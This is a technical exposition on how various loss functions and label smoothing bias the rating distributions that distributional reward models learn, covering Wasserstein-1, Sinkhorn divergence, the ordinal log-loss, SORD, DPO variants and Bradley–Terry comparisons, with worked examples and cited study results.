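When several people rate an item, the developer can compare the report with the histogram of their ratings. Thorarinsdottir and colleagues prove that Wasserstein-1 is generally not k-proper, meaning that the true distribution need not have the lowest expected loss against a histogram of k ratings. Their counterexample is a quantity distributed uniformly between 0 and 1. With one observation, the honest report has an expected loss of 1/3, the average distance between two random points, while a report that is certain of the midpoint has an expected loss of only 1/4. In simulations with up to 25 observations, a report concentrated on evenly spaced points, one per observation, also scored better than the true distribution.

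On a rating scale, let Hₖ be the share of m raters who gave rating k or lower. The loss is Σ |Pₖ − Hₖ|, and the expected value of each term is smallest when Pₖ is the median of Hₖ. If the raters are independent and each gives k or lower with probability Qₖ, the number who do so follows a Binomial(m, Qₖ) distribution, so the best Pₖ is that distribution's median divided by m. Qₖ never decreases as k increases, so neither do these medians, and together they form a valid report.

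With three raters and the split response, the median counts at the four thresholds are 1, 1, 1 and 2. Dividing by three and taking differences gives the report (1/3, 0, 0, 1/3, 1/3). Its expected loss is 0.844, compared with 0.912 for the honest report.

| Report for the split response | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True distribution | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| Best report with 1 rater | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
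| Best report with 3 raters | 0.33 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Best report with 5 raters | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

Apart from ties, every share in such a report is a multiple of 1/m, so the report can omit small groups of raters. If a share f of people would give the lowest rating, the best report assigns that rating zero whenever (1 − f)ᵐ is greater than one half, because most panels then contain nobody from the group. The same is true of the highest rating. With three raters, the best report omits a 20% minority at one end of the scale but reports a 21% minority as 33%. With up to six raters, it omits a 10% minority. If 1% of people would give a response the lowest rating because they find it dangerous, the best report omits them unless at least 69 people rate each item.

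Adding more items with three raters each does not move this minimum. Unlike with cross-entropy or the RPS, it also matters how the developer combines the ratings. If the developer averages Wasserstein-1 over individual ratings instead of computing it against their histogram, the one-rater problem returns, and the best report is certainty on the median even with a hundred raters.

### When transport losses are honest

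The best report under a transport loss is more accurate when each item has many raters. A binomial median differs from its mean by less than one count, so with m raters per item, each cumulative value in the best report is within 1/m of the truth. With 100 raters per item, as in ChaosNLI, the error is below one percentage point. A binomial median equals the mean when the mean is a whole number. For the split response with 20 raters, the error is therefore zero, because the expected counts at the four thresholds are 6, 8, 9 and 12.

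Thorarinsdottir and colleagues call a distance *asymptotically proper* if the truth becomes a best report as the number of observations grows without limit. Wasserstein-1 is asymptotically proper, as are many other distances that are not proper with only a few raters. But they advise against relying on this property, because it can be hard to tell whether the number of observations is large enough.

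The bias also disappears if the developer knows the target distribution exactly, for instance when a small model learns to copy the distributions of a larger one. The transport cost is then zero when the report matches the target, and positive for every other report if all costs between different categories are positive. If the cost between two categories were zero, the model could move probability between them without penalty.

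Even with exact targets, Wasserstein-1 can make a model report something other than the average distribution when it cannot tell items apart. Suppose three jokes look identical to the model, and 10%, 20% and 90% of people would laugh at them. If each judgment is a yes or no, the best single report is the median, 20%, under Wasserstein-1, but the mean, 40%, under the RPS or cross-entropy. The mean is the share of laughs over the three jokes together.

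### Biased gradients

Machine-learning researchers usually describe the same problem in terms of gradients. Training uses small samples, and it works as intended if the average gradient over those samples points towards the minimum of the true loss. *The Cramer Distance as a Solution to Biased Wasserstein Gradients* (Bellemare, Danihelka and colleagues, 2017) shows that Wasserstein losses violate this condition even for a yes-or-no question.

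In the earlier yes-or-no example, where the true share of yes answers was 0.55, the loss for a report θ and one person's answer is |θ − answer|. Its slope is +1 after a no and −1 after a yes, so the average slope is 0.45 − 0.55 = −0.10. Because this average doesn't depend on θ, training pushes the report up at a constant average rate until it reaches 1. Training on the true loss, |θ − 0.55|, would instead move the report to 0.55, where the slope changes sign.

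Their Theorem 1 has three parts, which cover Wasserstein losses of every order and any number of observations m:

- For every m, some pair of truth and report has an average gradient that differs from the correct one by at least 2/e², or about 0.27.
- The report with the lowest expected loss is in general different from the truth. With six observations and a true share of 0.6, it is 2/3.
- Some uncertain events have certainty as their best report. With five observations and a true share of 0.9, the best report is 1.

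The first part is consistent with the good behaviour of transport losses when raters are numerous, because the pair of probabilities can change with m. In the proof, the truth moves closer to 1 as m grows. For any fixed truth and report, Bellemare and colleagues prove that the Wasserstein-1 gradient converges to the correct one under mild conditions. In practice, no number of raters is enough for all items, because rarer opinions need more raters.

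They also prove that among losses that sum |Pₖ − Hₖ|ᵃ over thresholds, only the one with a = 2 has unbiased gradients. They call this loss the Cramér distance. On a rating scale, it is the squared earth mover's distance.

They left open whether a practical, unbiased way to minimise the Wasserstein loss exists. *Proper Losses for Discrete Generative Models* (Kimpara, Frongillo and Waggoner, 2023) uses the classical result that a function of the true distribution has an unbiased estimate from m independent observations only if it is a polynomial of degree at most m in the true shares. The squared gap (Pₖ − Qₖ)² is a polynomial, but the absolute gap |Pₖ − Qₖ| is not, because it has a kink where the two values meet. No loss computed from a fixed number of ratings can therefore equal Wasserstein-1 on average.

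Cross-entropy passes the test because −Σ qᵢ log pᵢ is linear in the true shares, so one rating is enough. Kimpara and colleagues also consider drawing a random number of observations, which allows estimates of some quantities given by infinite power series. Wasserstein-1 would still fail, because a power series has no kinks either.

When a generative model outputs samples instead of probabilities, its samples add noise to the loss. *On the Finite Sample Bias of Minimizing Expected Wasserstein Loss* considers two samples from the same family of distributions and finds that the parameter for one that minimizes the expected loss is generally not the parameter that produced the other. The paper proposes a correction that removes this bias when the family contains the true distribution. A rating model outputs its five probabilities directly, so it can use a strictly proper score instead.

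Some developers mix a transport loss with cross-entropy. Bellemare and colleagues note that two earlier groups needed such mixtures to get good results, and suspect this was because of biased gradients. Mixing reduces the distortion but doesn't remove it. With one rating per item and equal weights on Wasserstein-1 and cross-entropy, the best report for the split response is about (0.21, 0.10, 0.06, 0.20, 0.43). This report keeps both peaks, but its probability for a rating of 1 is almost a third below the true value.

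### Entropy-regularised transport

Transport costs are slow to compute when there are many categories, so developers often use a smoothed version that Sinkhorn's algorithm can compute quickly. *Interpolating between Optimal Transport and MMD using Sinkhorn Divergences* (Feydy, Séjourné and colleagues, 2018) defines the smoothed cost OTε(p, t) as the lowest value, over all transport plans, of the transport cost plus ε times a penalty. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the transport plan and a plan that pairs points from p and t independently. A larger ε therefore favours plans closer to independent pairing.

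Smoothing has the odd effect that moving a distribution onto itself now costs something. The *Sinkhorn divergence* subtracts these self-costs:

Sε(p, t) = OTε(p, t) − ½OTε(p, p) − ½OTε(t, t).

Feydy and colleagues prove that, for common costs including distance, this divergence is lowest only at p = t. Their theorem assumes that the target t is known, and the result is different when single ratings are used in place of t.

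If t is a single rating y, only one plan exists and it already counts as independent pairing, so the penalty is zero. The first term is then the average distance Σ pᵢ|i − y| for every ε, and the last term is zero. What remains is

Σ pᵢ|i − y| − ½OTε(p, p).

When ε is zero, the self-cost is zero too, and the loss is Wasserstein-1. As ε grows without limit, the self-cost approaches the average distance between two independent draws from the report. The loss then becomes the kernel form of the RPS, with its full credit for spread. At values in between, the credit is smaller, and the best report for the split response is generally not the true distribution:

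| Regularisation ε | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Wasserstein-1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.86 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.23 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| Unlimited (RPS) | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.40 |

The row for ε = 1 is the most misleading because it looks like a sensible, moderately uncertain forecast with one peak at 4, even though 70% of raters chose one of the two extremes.

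Leaving out the self-costs is worse, because with single ratings the best report is then certainty on the median for every ε. Feydy and colleagues show that even when the target is known exactly, the smoothed cost is lowest for a report narrower than the target, and that this report shrinks to the median as ε grows. A developer who uses a Sinkhorn library should therefore check whether it subtracts the self-costs.

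The same mathematics can produce an honest loss. Waghmare and Ziegel review a general theorem that turns any strictly concave function of a distribution into a strictly proper score, and half the self-cost is such a function. Mensch, Blondel and Peyré (2019), in *Geometric Losses for Distributional Learning*, build a closely related loss from it. Their model outputs one unrestricted score fᵢ per category, as usual, but a "geometric softmax" that uses the distances between categories converts the scores into probabilities. With Ω(t) = −½OT₂(t, t), where the subscript is the value of ε, the loss is

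Ω*(f) + Ω(t) − Σ tᵢfᵢ.

Here Ω*(f) is the maximum of Σ aᵢfᵢ − Ω(a) over all distributions a, and the geometric softmax outputs the distribution that attains it. The term Ω(t) doesn't involve the model, and the rest of the loss depends on the target only through Σ tᵢfᵢ. Replacing single ratings with their average therefore doesn't affect training, and the expected loss is lowest when the geometric softmax outputs the true distribution.

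The gains in the paper's experiments on ordered categories were slight. Averaged over several datasets, linear models trained with this loss scored 0.44 on the transport-based divergence it targets, where lower is better, while logistic regression scored 0.46. Their accuracy was 65%, compared with 66% for logistic regression. The geometric softmax also requires a numerical optimisation for each prediction, which increased computation about tenfold in the image experiments. For five ordered ratings, the RPS gives the same guarantee with almost no extra computation.

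### Distances that ignore the order of the ratings

Developers sometimes choose a familiar distance between distributions and apply it to individual ratings. Waghmare and Ziegel note that the Kullback–Leibler divergence is the only one of the *f-divergences*, a large family of such distances, that corresponds to a proper score.

Total variation is half the sum of the absolute gaps between two distributions. Against a single rating, it equals one minus the probability the model assigned to that rating. Its expected value is 1 − Σ pᵢqᵢ, which is linear in the report, so the model minimizes it by putting all its probability on the most common rating. For the split response, putting all the probability on 5 gives an expected loss of 0.60, while reporting the true distribution gives 0.715. Training a softmax on the mean absolute error between its output and the observed label has the same effect,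 because that error is total variation multiplied by a constant.

The squared Hellinger distance compares the square roots of probabilities. Against one rating y, it equals 1 − √pᵧ, where pᵧ is the probability the model reports for that rating. The best report is therefore proportional to the squares of the true shares, which for the split response gives about (0.32, 0.04, 0.01, 0.08, 0.56). Thorarinsdottir and colleagues simulated the unsquared distance with two categories. When the true share was 25%, a report of 10% scored better than the honest one with 1, 2, 5, 6 and 10 observations.

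The Jensen–Shannon divergence averages the Kullback–Leibler divergences from each of the two distributions to their midpoint. Against a single rating to which the model gave probability a, it simplifies to

log 2 + ½[a log a − (1 + a) log(1 + a)].

The loss is therefore local, and it must be improper because the log score is the only proper local score. For the split response, the best report under this loss raises the share of 5s from 40% to 57% and lowers the share of 2s from 10% to 2%. It keeps the two peaks but makes the minority views between them look much rarer than they are.

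A developer who reverses the Kullback–Leibler divergence can avoid infinite losses by replacing the zeros in the target with a small number, but the best report then depends on that number. For the split response, the best report puts 38% on 5, close to the truth, if each rating that the rater did not choose gets 0.02, but 60% if each gets 0.0002.

Taking the square root of the RPS, as *NIMA* does, distorts reports. Each possible rating corresponds to a point whose coordinates are its four cumulative values. The RPS is the squared distance from the report to the observed point, and the mean of the points, which is the true distribution, minimises the average squared distance. The square root of the RPS is the distance itself, and a different point, the geometric median, minimises the average distance. With one rating per item, the best report for the split response under this loss is about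 (0.18, 0.07, 0.04, 0.19, 0.52).

### Log losses with weights

Castagnos and colleagues wanted a log loss that penalises distant errors more heavily. Their *ordinal log-loss* is

−Σ d(y, i)ᵃ log(1 − pᵢ),

where d(y, i) is the distance between the observed rating and rating i, and a is a positive exponent. The loss penalises probability on wrong ratings instead of rewarding probability on the right one, and the penalty increases with distance.

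With an exponent of 1, the expected loss is −Σ Cᵢ log(1 − pᵢ), where Cᵢ is again the average distance from rating i. At the minimum, each 1 − pᵢ is proportional to Cᵢ, as long as this leaves no probability below zero. For five ratings, the values of 1 − pᵢ must add up to 4. The average distances for the split response add up to 9.05, so the best report is pᵢ = 1 − 4Cᵢ/9.05, or about (0.01, 0.18, 0.27, 0.31, 0.23). This report gives a rating of 1 a probability of about 1%, although 30% of raters would choose it, and gives the rare rating of 3 about 27%.

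With larger exponents, the best report hides even more of the true distribution. At 1.5, which Castagnos and colleagues recommend as a compromise, the best report is about (0, 0.19, 0.37, 0.35, 0.09). At 2, it is about (0, 0.18, 0.45, 0.36, 0), with nothing at either end of the scale. In their tests on reviews and other texts, training with this loss generally avoided large errors better than training with cross-entropy. But they judged each model by the single label it predicted, and a label near the middle does well on such measures when the true label is at one end or the other.

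The distance weights cause the whole problem, since the best pᵢ equals qᵢ when every pair of different ratings has the same distance. The best pᵢ also equals qᵢ when there are only two categories, because the loss then reduces to the ordinary log score. Adding raters doesn't fix the problem, because the loss scores each rating separately and its expected value stays the same.

Class weights in cross-entropy have a similar effect. Developers often multiply the loss for rare categories so that those categories count more in training. Brehmer and Gneiting give the best report in this case as proportional to the true share times the weight. If a developer doubles the weight on 1s, the best report for the split response is about (0.46, 0.08, 0.04, 0.12, 0.31), and the reported mean falls from 3.25 to 2.73. The developer can easily undo this distortion by dividing the model's output by the weights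 and rescaling it to sum to one.

### Losses that elicit one number

Some losses are meant to elicit only a summary of the ratings. Squared error elicits the mean, and absolute error elicits the median. The *quantile loss* generalises absolute error by penalising guesses that are too low and too high at different rates. If the penalty per step is nine times as large for a guess that is too low as for one that is too high, the best guess is the lowest rating that at least 90% of raters would not exceed, which is 5 for the split response.

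A developer can apply these losses to a model that outputs a full distribution by scoring only its mean or median. This score is proper but not strictly proper, because different distributions can have the same mean or median.

Waghmare and Ziegel point out that no loss elicits the variance on its own, although some elicit the mean and variance together. One of these is the log score of a bell curve, which gives the correct variance of about 2.99 for the split response, even though the curve's single peak does not show the two camps.

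In the table below, "several ratings" means the developer scores the report once against the histogram of those ratings. If the loss is defined for individual ratings, the developer instead averages the loss over them.

| Loss | Best report from one rating per item | Best report from several ratings per item |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, Brier score, RPS, threshold cross-entropy | True distribution | True distribution |
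| Geometric logistic loss | True distribution | True distribution |
| Wasserstein-1 | Certainty on the median | Binomial median at each threshold; approaches the truth with many raters |
| Transport with squared distance | Certainty on the rating nearest the mean | Approaches the truth with many raters |
| Transport with other costs | Certainty on the category with the lowest average cost | Approaches the truth with many raters if all costs between categories are positive |
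| Sinkhorn divergence | Between certainty on the median and the truth, depending on ε | Approaches the truth with many raters |
| Smoothed transport without self-costs | Certainty on the median | Too narrow, even with unlimited raters |
| Total variation | Certainty on the most common rating | Approaches the truth with many raters |
| Squared Hellinger, Jensen–Shannon | Common ratings exaggerated | Approaches the truth with many raters |
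| Reverse Kullback–Leibler | Depends on the number that replaces zeros | Influence of that number fades with many raters |
| Square root of the RPS | Geometric median of the possible outcomes | Approaches the truth with many raters |
| Ordinal log-loss | Probability shifted towards the middle of the scale | Same distortion with any number of raters |
| Class-weighted cross-entropy | True shares multiplied by the weights | Same distortion, which the developer can undo |
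| Squared error | Mean only | Mean only |
| Absolute error, quantile loss | Median or chosen quantile only | Median or chosen quantile only |

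## What label smoothing does to the reported distribution

Label smoothing changes the training labels but not the loss function. If a rater gives a 5, the ordinary label puts all its probability on 5. A developer who smooths the labels moves a fixed share of that probability, often 10%, onto other ratings and then trains with cross-entropy. The technique comes from image classification, where each picture has one right answer and smoothing keeps the model from putting too much probability on it. With human ratings, smoothing also shifts the report that minimizes expected loss away from the true distribution.

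### Spreading the probability evenly

Label smoothing usually mixes each label with a uniform distribution over all K ratings (Müller, Kornblith and Hinton, 2019, *When Does Label Smoothing Help?*). The observed rating gets probability 1 − a + a/K, where a is the amount of smoothing, and every other rating gets a/K. With five possible ratings and a = 0.1, the label for a rating of 5 is (0.02, 0.02, 0.02, 0.02, 0.92).

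Cross-entropy is linear in the label, so its expected value depends only on the average label, and the earlier proof for the log score shows that the best report equals this average:

pᵢ = (1 − a)qᵢ + a/K,

where q is the true distribution. For the split response, smoothing moves the best report from (0.30, 0.10, 0.05, 0.15, 0.40) to (0.29, 0.11, 0.065, 0.155, 0.38). The Brier score and the RPS have the same minimum. *Regularization via Structural Label Smoothing* (2020) points out that smoothing is equivalent, on average, to changing some labels at random. Here it is as if a tenth of the raters had picked a rating by rolling a five-sided die.

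Label smoothing changes the mean only slightly. Every item's mean moves a tenth of the way towards 3, so the split response falls from 3.25 to 3.225 and the ranking of responses by mean stays the same. Smoothing distorts measures of disagreement more. The standard deviation of the bland response, which gets mostly 3s, rises from 0.43 to 0.61, while that of the split response falls slightly, from 1.73 to 1.70. If the reward is the mean minus 0.4 standard deviations, the bland response's lead over the split response shrinks from 0.52 to 0.44. Smoothing distorts the probabilities of rare ratings most, raising a rating that nobody would give to 2% and one that 1% of raters would give to 2.9%.

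### Undoing the distortion

A developer who knows a can solve the formula for the true shares:

qᵢ = (pᵢ − a/K) / (1 − a).

The developer should first check which convention the software uses. Some papers spread the moved probability over the other categories only. Under that convention, a setting of 0.1 with five ratings corresponds to a = 0.125 here.

The correction can return impossible values. If a trained model assigns 1.5% to a rating, which is below the 2% floor, the corrected share is −0.6%. Setting such values to zero and rescaling the rest gives a valid distribution but introduces a bias, because it removes only the errors that push a share below zero.

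A worse problem arises when the model has not learned the average label. If it has memorised training data with one rating per item, it puts 92% on 5 for a response that was rated 5. The correction raises this to 100%, which restores the overconfidence that smoothing was meant to prevent.

Yamasaki and Tanaka (2023), in *Label Smoothing is Robustification against Model Misspecification*, analyse the case of two categories. Reading the smoothed model's output as a probability gives an inconsistent estimate, meaning it does not approach the true probability however much training data there is. They study a modified method that avoids this problem. It uses data less efficiently than ordinary logistic regression when the model can represent the true probabilities, but is more robust when the model cannot.

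Smoothing the report as well as the label is one way to build the correction into training. The loss then compares (1 − a)pᵢ + a/K with the smoothed label, and its expected value is lowest only when p = q. No corrected share can be negative, and a few stray ratings cannot dominate training because the penalty has a maximum.

### Smoothing by distance

Uniform label smoothing gives a 4 and a 1 the same probability when the observed rating is 5. Díaz and Marathe (2019), in *Soft Labels for Ordinal Regression*, proposed labels that account for the distance between ratings, which later papers call SORD. In the version in *Exploring Ordinality in Text Classification* (2024), the label for an observed rating y gives each rating k a probability proportional to exp(−β|k − y|). With β = 1, the label for a 5 is about (0.01, 0.03, 0.09, 0.23, 0.64) over ratings 1 to 5.

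Let M(k, y) be the probability that the label for y gives to k. The best report is again the average label,

pₖ = Σ M(k, y) q_y, summed over y,

which is the true distribution multiplied by a fixed matrix. For the split response this gives about (0.22, 0.15, 0.13, 0.20, 0.29). The share of 3s, the rarest rating, rises from 5% to 13%, and the two ends of the scale together fall from 70% to 51%. The standard deviations of the split and bland responses, 1.73 and 0.43, become 1.54 and 1.00, so the contrast between a contested response and a dull one mostly disappears.

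The developer can recover the true distribution by multiplying the report by the inverse of the matrix, but this magnifies errors. An error of one percentage point in the share of 3s becomes 2.6 points, compared with 1.1 when correcting for even smoothing. If the model reported 11% for 3, with the right shares for 2 and 4, the corrected value would be about −1%.

Some developers use a bell curve for the label. *Modeling Subjectivity in Cognitive Appraisal with Language Models* (2025) centres the curve on the observed rating, after checking that most of the ratings in the data had a single peak. This check matters because a bell curve around each rating blurs a split audience in the same way as SORD. *Teaching Large Language Models to Regress Accurate Image Quality Scores* (2025) fits a bell curve to the scores that people gave an image and divides it among five levels, which suits images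 on which people roughly agree. For the split response, a curve with the right mean and variance, cut halfway between ratings and rescaled, gives the largest share, about 27%, to a rating of 3. No matrix can recover the split from this label, because a single-peaked distribution with the same mean and variance produces the same label.

### Smoothing does not repair Wasserstein-1

With one rating per item, Wasserstein-1 rewards putting all the probability on the median rating. Smoothing the labels spreads the report over all the ratings but doesn't fix this problem. At each point on the scale, the best cumulative probability is still the median of the labels' cumulative probabilities, and smoothing only rescales those. For the split response with a = 0.1, the best cumulative values are 0.02, 0.04, 0.06 and 0.98, which correspond to the last row below.

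| Best report for the split response | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, no smoothing (the true distribution) | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| Cross-entropy, even smoothing of 0.1 | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.065 | 0.155 | 0.38 |
| Cross-entropy, smoothing by distance with β = 1 | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Wasserstein-1, even smoothing of 0.1, one rating per item | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.92 | 0.02 |

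A response that every rater would give a 4 has the same best report under this loss. The 8% outside the peak comes from the developer's choice of a and contains no information about the raters. This is relevant to Li and colleagues' distributional reward model, which combines a transport loss with a targeted form of smoothing.

### Why a biased target can still help

Smoothing evenly across the ratings introduces a bias that is small compared with the errors of an overfitted model. Suppose three people rate the split response and the model memorises their histogram. On average, its Brier score is 0.238 worse than that of an honest report. If the model memorises the smoothed histogram instead, with a = 0.1, the gap falls to 0.194. The same smoothing would worsen the score of a model that had learned the true distribution by less than 0.001. Under the log score, the unsmoothed histogram has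 an infinite expected penalty because it always omits at least two of the five ratings, while smoothing raises the perfect model's expected penalty by only 0.003 nats.

Smoothing also removes the incentive for a model to become ever more confident. With ordinary cross-entropy, a model that memorises a single rating can always lower its loss by raising that rating's score. With smoothed labels, the loss is lowest when that score exceeds each of the others by log(0.92/0.02), or about 3.8. *Bag of Tricks for Image Classification with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) measured such gaps in two trained image classifiers and found that with smoothing they clustered around their theoretical value, with fewer extremes.

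So whether to smooth depends on how badly the model overfits. A developer can decide by trying several values of a and comparing log scores on held-out ratings. Those ratings must stay unsmoothed, or the test will reward the same distorted report as the training does.

### Comparisons between two responses

Much preference data records only which of two responses a person preferred. The usual Bradley–Terry model gives each response a reward and sets the probability that a rater prefers A to B at σ(m), where m is A's reward minus B's and σ(m) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ). If a share π of raters prefer A, cross-entropy is lowest when m = log(π/(1 − π)).

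For two options, developers usually write the smoothing as ε, the probability moved to the response that the rater rejected. The average label for A becomes ε + (1 − 2ε)π, and the best margin is

m = log[(ε + (1 − 2ε)π) / (1 − ε − (1 − 2ε)π)].

Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025) introduce *GRAM*, a reward model that reads both responses and predicts which is better. They show that the smoothed loss equals the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss plus ε times the margin in favour of the preferred response. With ε = 0.1, this penalty puts the lowest loss at a margin of only 2.2, even if everyone prefers A.

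The same smoothing appears in direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, describe the smoothed version, known as conservative DPO, as a way to cope with mislabelled pairs. They assume that each recorded preference is reversed with probability ε, and they object that the conservative loss is biased. Their alternative subtracts the reversed loss instead of adding it:

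[(1 − ε)L(A over B) − εL(B over A)] / (1 − 2ε),

where L is the ordinary loss and the data say that a rater preferred A. Averaged over random reversals, the unwanted terms cancel and the loss on the clean label remains. Its best predicted share is (π − ε)/(1 − 2ε), where π is now the recorded share.

The two methods therefore move the margin in opposite directions:

| Recorded share preferring A | Margin without smoothing | Margin with smoothing of 0.1 | Margin after correcting for 10% reversals |
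|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.51 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 0.85 | 1.47 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 1.52 | no limit |
| 99% | 4.60 | 2.11 | no limit |

Which column is right depends on why the raters differ. If 25% of them really prefer B, the unsmoothed margin gives the honest distribution, and the correction understates the minority at 19%. If 10% of the labels are mistakes, the correct minority share is 19%, and smoothing moves the report further from it, to 30%, by adding noise to labels that are already noisy. The comparisons alone cannot show which explanation is right, because a recorded split of 75 to 25 could come from divided raters who make no mistakes or from unanimous raters whose labels are wrong a quarter of the time.

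Chowdhury and colleagues removed this ambiguity in their tests. They used a sentiment classifier to label pairs of film reviews, kept only the pairs with a clear winner, and then reversed 40% of the labels. After 1,000 steps of direct training, the average reward was 0.88 for ordinary DPO, 0.83 for the conservative version and 0.99 for the corrected one. Smoothing did help when they trained a reward model first. The language model then scored 0.87 with smoothing, 0.78 without it and 0.94 with the correction. These results support the correction for mislabelled data, but the experiment included no genuine disagreements, only labels that had been deliberately reversed.

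*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) lets the reversal rate vary from pair to pair. Its loss gives little weight to a label to which the model assigns low probability. If the model gives the recorded preference a probability of 2% and the reversal rate is 10%, the pair has a training weight of 0.14, compared with 0.98 under ordinary DPO and 0.88 under conservative DPO. This helps against careless labelling, but it would also discount the sincere judgments of a minority.

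### Tests of smoothing

Early evidence came from tasks with one right answer. Müller and colleagues measured the expected calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence in its top answer and how often that answer is correct. Smoothing lowered it from 0.150 to 0.024 for one image classifier, from 0.071 to 0.035 for another and from 0.056 to 0.019 for a translation model. But the translation model's log score got worse, even after they adjusted the confidence of both the smoothed and unsmoothed versions. They also found that smoothing erased information about how an image resembled the wrong classes. That loss would be serious for ratings, because the probabilities of the less likely ratings describe how raters disagree.

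*Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) found the same benefit in fine-tuned language models, where smoothing of 0.1 reduced calibration error without lowering accuracy.

Tests on reward models have mostly measured whether the model picks the preferred response. For a generative reward model with 8 billion parameters, Wang and colleagues report that smoothing of 0.1 raised accuracy on one benchmark from 80.0% to 80.7% and lowered it on another from 80.3% to 79.5%. Smoothing had a larger effect on language models trained with these rewards, raising their win rate from 6.8% to 8.8%. In *CMI-RewardBench* (2026), smoothing during pretraining on machine-made labels raised a music reward model's later accuracy from 75.2% to 77.8% for musicality and from 71.0% to 74.0% for fit to the instructions. Without smoothing, the model had become overconfident on real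 data. The smoothed pretraining was also limited to 1.5 epochs, which may explain part of the gain.

A fixed amount of smoothing can be enough when only overall rankings matter. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) uses an LLM judge's comparisons to estimate chatbots' Elo ratings. The average error was 17.5 points when every winner got a label of 0.75, and 17.8 when labels varied with the judge's score gap. The 0.75 was picked in hindsight as the best of five constants, but the result is plausible because errors about single comparisons average out over a whole ranking. Those errors still matter to someone who wants to know how people would judge one particular response.

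### Smoothed labels against real rater distributions

*Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (Bisharat, Skees and colleagues, 2026) directly compares label smoothing with training on the share of raters who chose each label. The data are Instagram comments, each rated by five crowd workers as not cyberbullying, mild, moderate or severe. The main test uses 9,553 comments that at least three workers considered cyberbullying and that had a single most common severity level. The models predicted the shares of mild, moderate and severe ratings. Only 4.1% of the comments had five identical ratings.

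All the models used the same pretrained text encoder and training settings. One learned from majority labels, one from majority labels with smoothing of 0.1 and one from majority labels softened by SORD with β = 1. Two more learned from the histograms: a hierarchical model, which first separates mild from the rest, and a flat model with a three-way softmax. Bisharat and colleagues tested each model on comments from posts it had not seen, before and after *calibration*, which here means passing its output through a map with 12 parameters that they had fitted to the training histograms. Lower is better on all three measures:

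| Training labels | Total variation, before → after | Brier score, before → after | Log score, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 0.318 → 0.233 | 0.294 → 0.144 | 1.244 → 0.764 |
| Majority, even smoothing | 0.319 → 0.231 | 0.271 → 0.143 | 1.116 → 0.761 |
| Majority, SORD | 0.280 → 0.231 | 0.167 → 0.143 | 0.847 → 0.760 |
| Histogram, hierarchical model | 0.233 → 0.228 | 0.155 → 0.137 | 0.794 → 0.755 |
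| Histogram, flat model | 0.233 → 0.226 | 0.157 → 0.136 | 0.793 → 0.751 |

Even a perfect model would have a Brier score of about 0.069 here, because five ratings are a noisy sample. Uniform smoothing closed only a tenth of the gap between the majority-label score and that floor, while SORD closed more than half. The amount of smoothing probably explains much of the difference. In about three quarters of the comments, no severity level received more than three of the five ratings, but the uniformly smoothed labels put at least 90% on the majority level, compared with 58% to 67% for SORD. A run with much stronger uniform smoothing would have shown how much the order of the levels contributes, but the study used only one setting.

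SORD's fixed rule was wrong in places. When the majority rated a comment mild, 96% of the dissenting severity ratings were moderate, but SORD assigns 27% of the dissent to severe. When the majority chose severe, 27% of the dissenters chose mild, which matches SORD's rule.

Calibration nearly erased the differences between the three kinds of majority label. This is consistent with the mathematics, since smoothing applies the same distortion to every item and a fixed map can remove much of it. Most of the improvement came from reducing overconfidence. Temperature scaling, which adjusts a model's confidence with a single number, lowered the majority-label model's Brier score to 0.182 without using any histograms.

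After calibration, training on histograms still did slightly better than either kind of smoothing, by 0.006 in Brier score, but the difference was not significant once Bisharat and colleagues corrected for the number of comparisons. The advantage over plain majority labels was significant after the correction, and it recurred with five different random seeds and when they scored the models on a rating hidden from training. On two other datasets, about irony and abuse, training on histograms also helped a little beyond calibration, but they did not test smoothing there.

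None of the methods identified which comments would divide people. The correlation between the spread of the model's report and the spread of the ratings was only 0.12 for the hierarchical model trained on histograms, and 0.14 after calibration. A model's reports can therefore match the overall amount of disagreement and still be a poor guide to how much people disagree about a particular comment.

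Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026) make a related criticism of ordinary smoothing in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, which is that it uses the same constant for every item, however much people disagree. When they calibrated models after training, one randomly chosen rating per item worked as well as the full distribution. Bisharat and colleagues found the same for their map, which reached a Brier score of 0.146 with either one rating per comment or all five. A developer with few ratings per item can therefore keep the individual ratings as labels and correct overconfidence afterwards, without choosing an amount of smoothing in advance.

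## Why comparisons between two responses may not reveal the distribution of ratings

Many developers of distributional reward models have records of which of two responses a person preferred but no ratings, and they train the model to predict those choices. A loss can reward the model for predicting the exact share of people who prefer A to B and still leave the two rating distributions undetermined. Some published losses even score false distributions better than the true ones.

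### What the log loss recovers

For a single comparison, the log loss is the log score with two categories, so it is strictly proper. It is lowest only when p, the model's probability that a rater prefers A, equals the true share of raters who prefer A. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, extend this result to whole datasets by proving that the Bradley–Terry loss, in which p = σ(r_A − r_B) for rewards r_A and r_B, equals a constant plus a multiple of the average Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true comparison shares to the predicted ones. If some set of rewards reproduces every true share, those rewards minimize the loss. Adding the same number to all the rewards for a prompt leaves the predicted shares unchanged, so the rewards have no natural zero.

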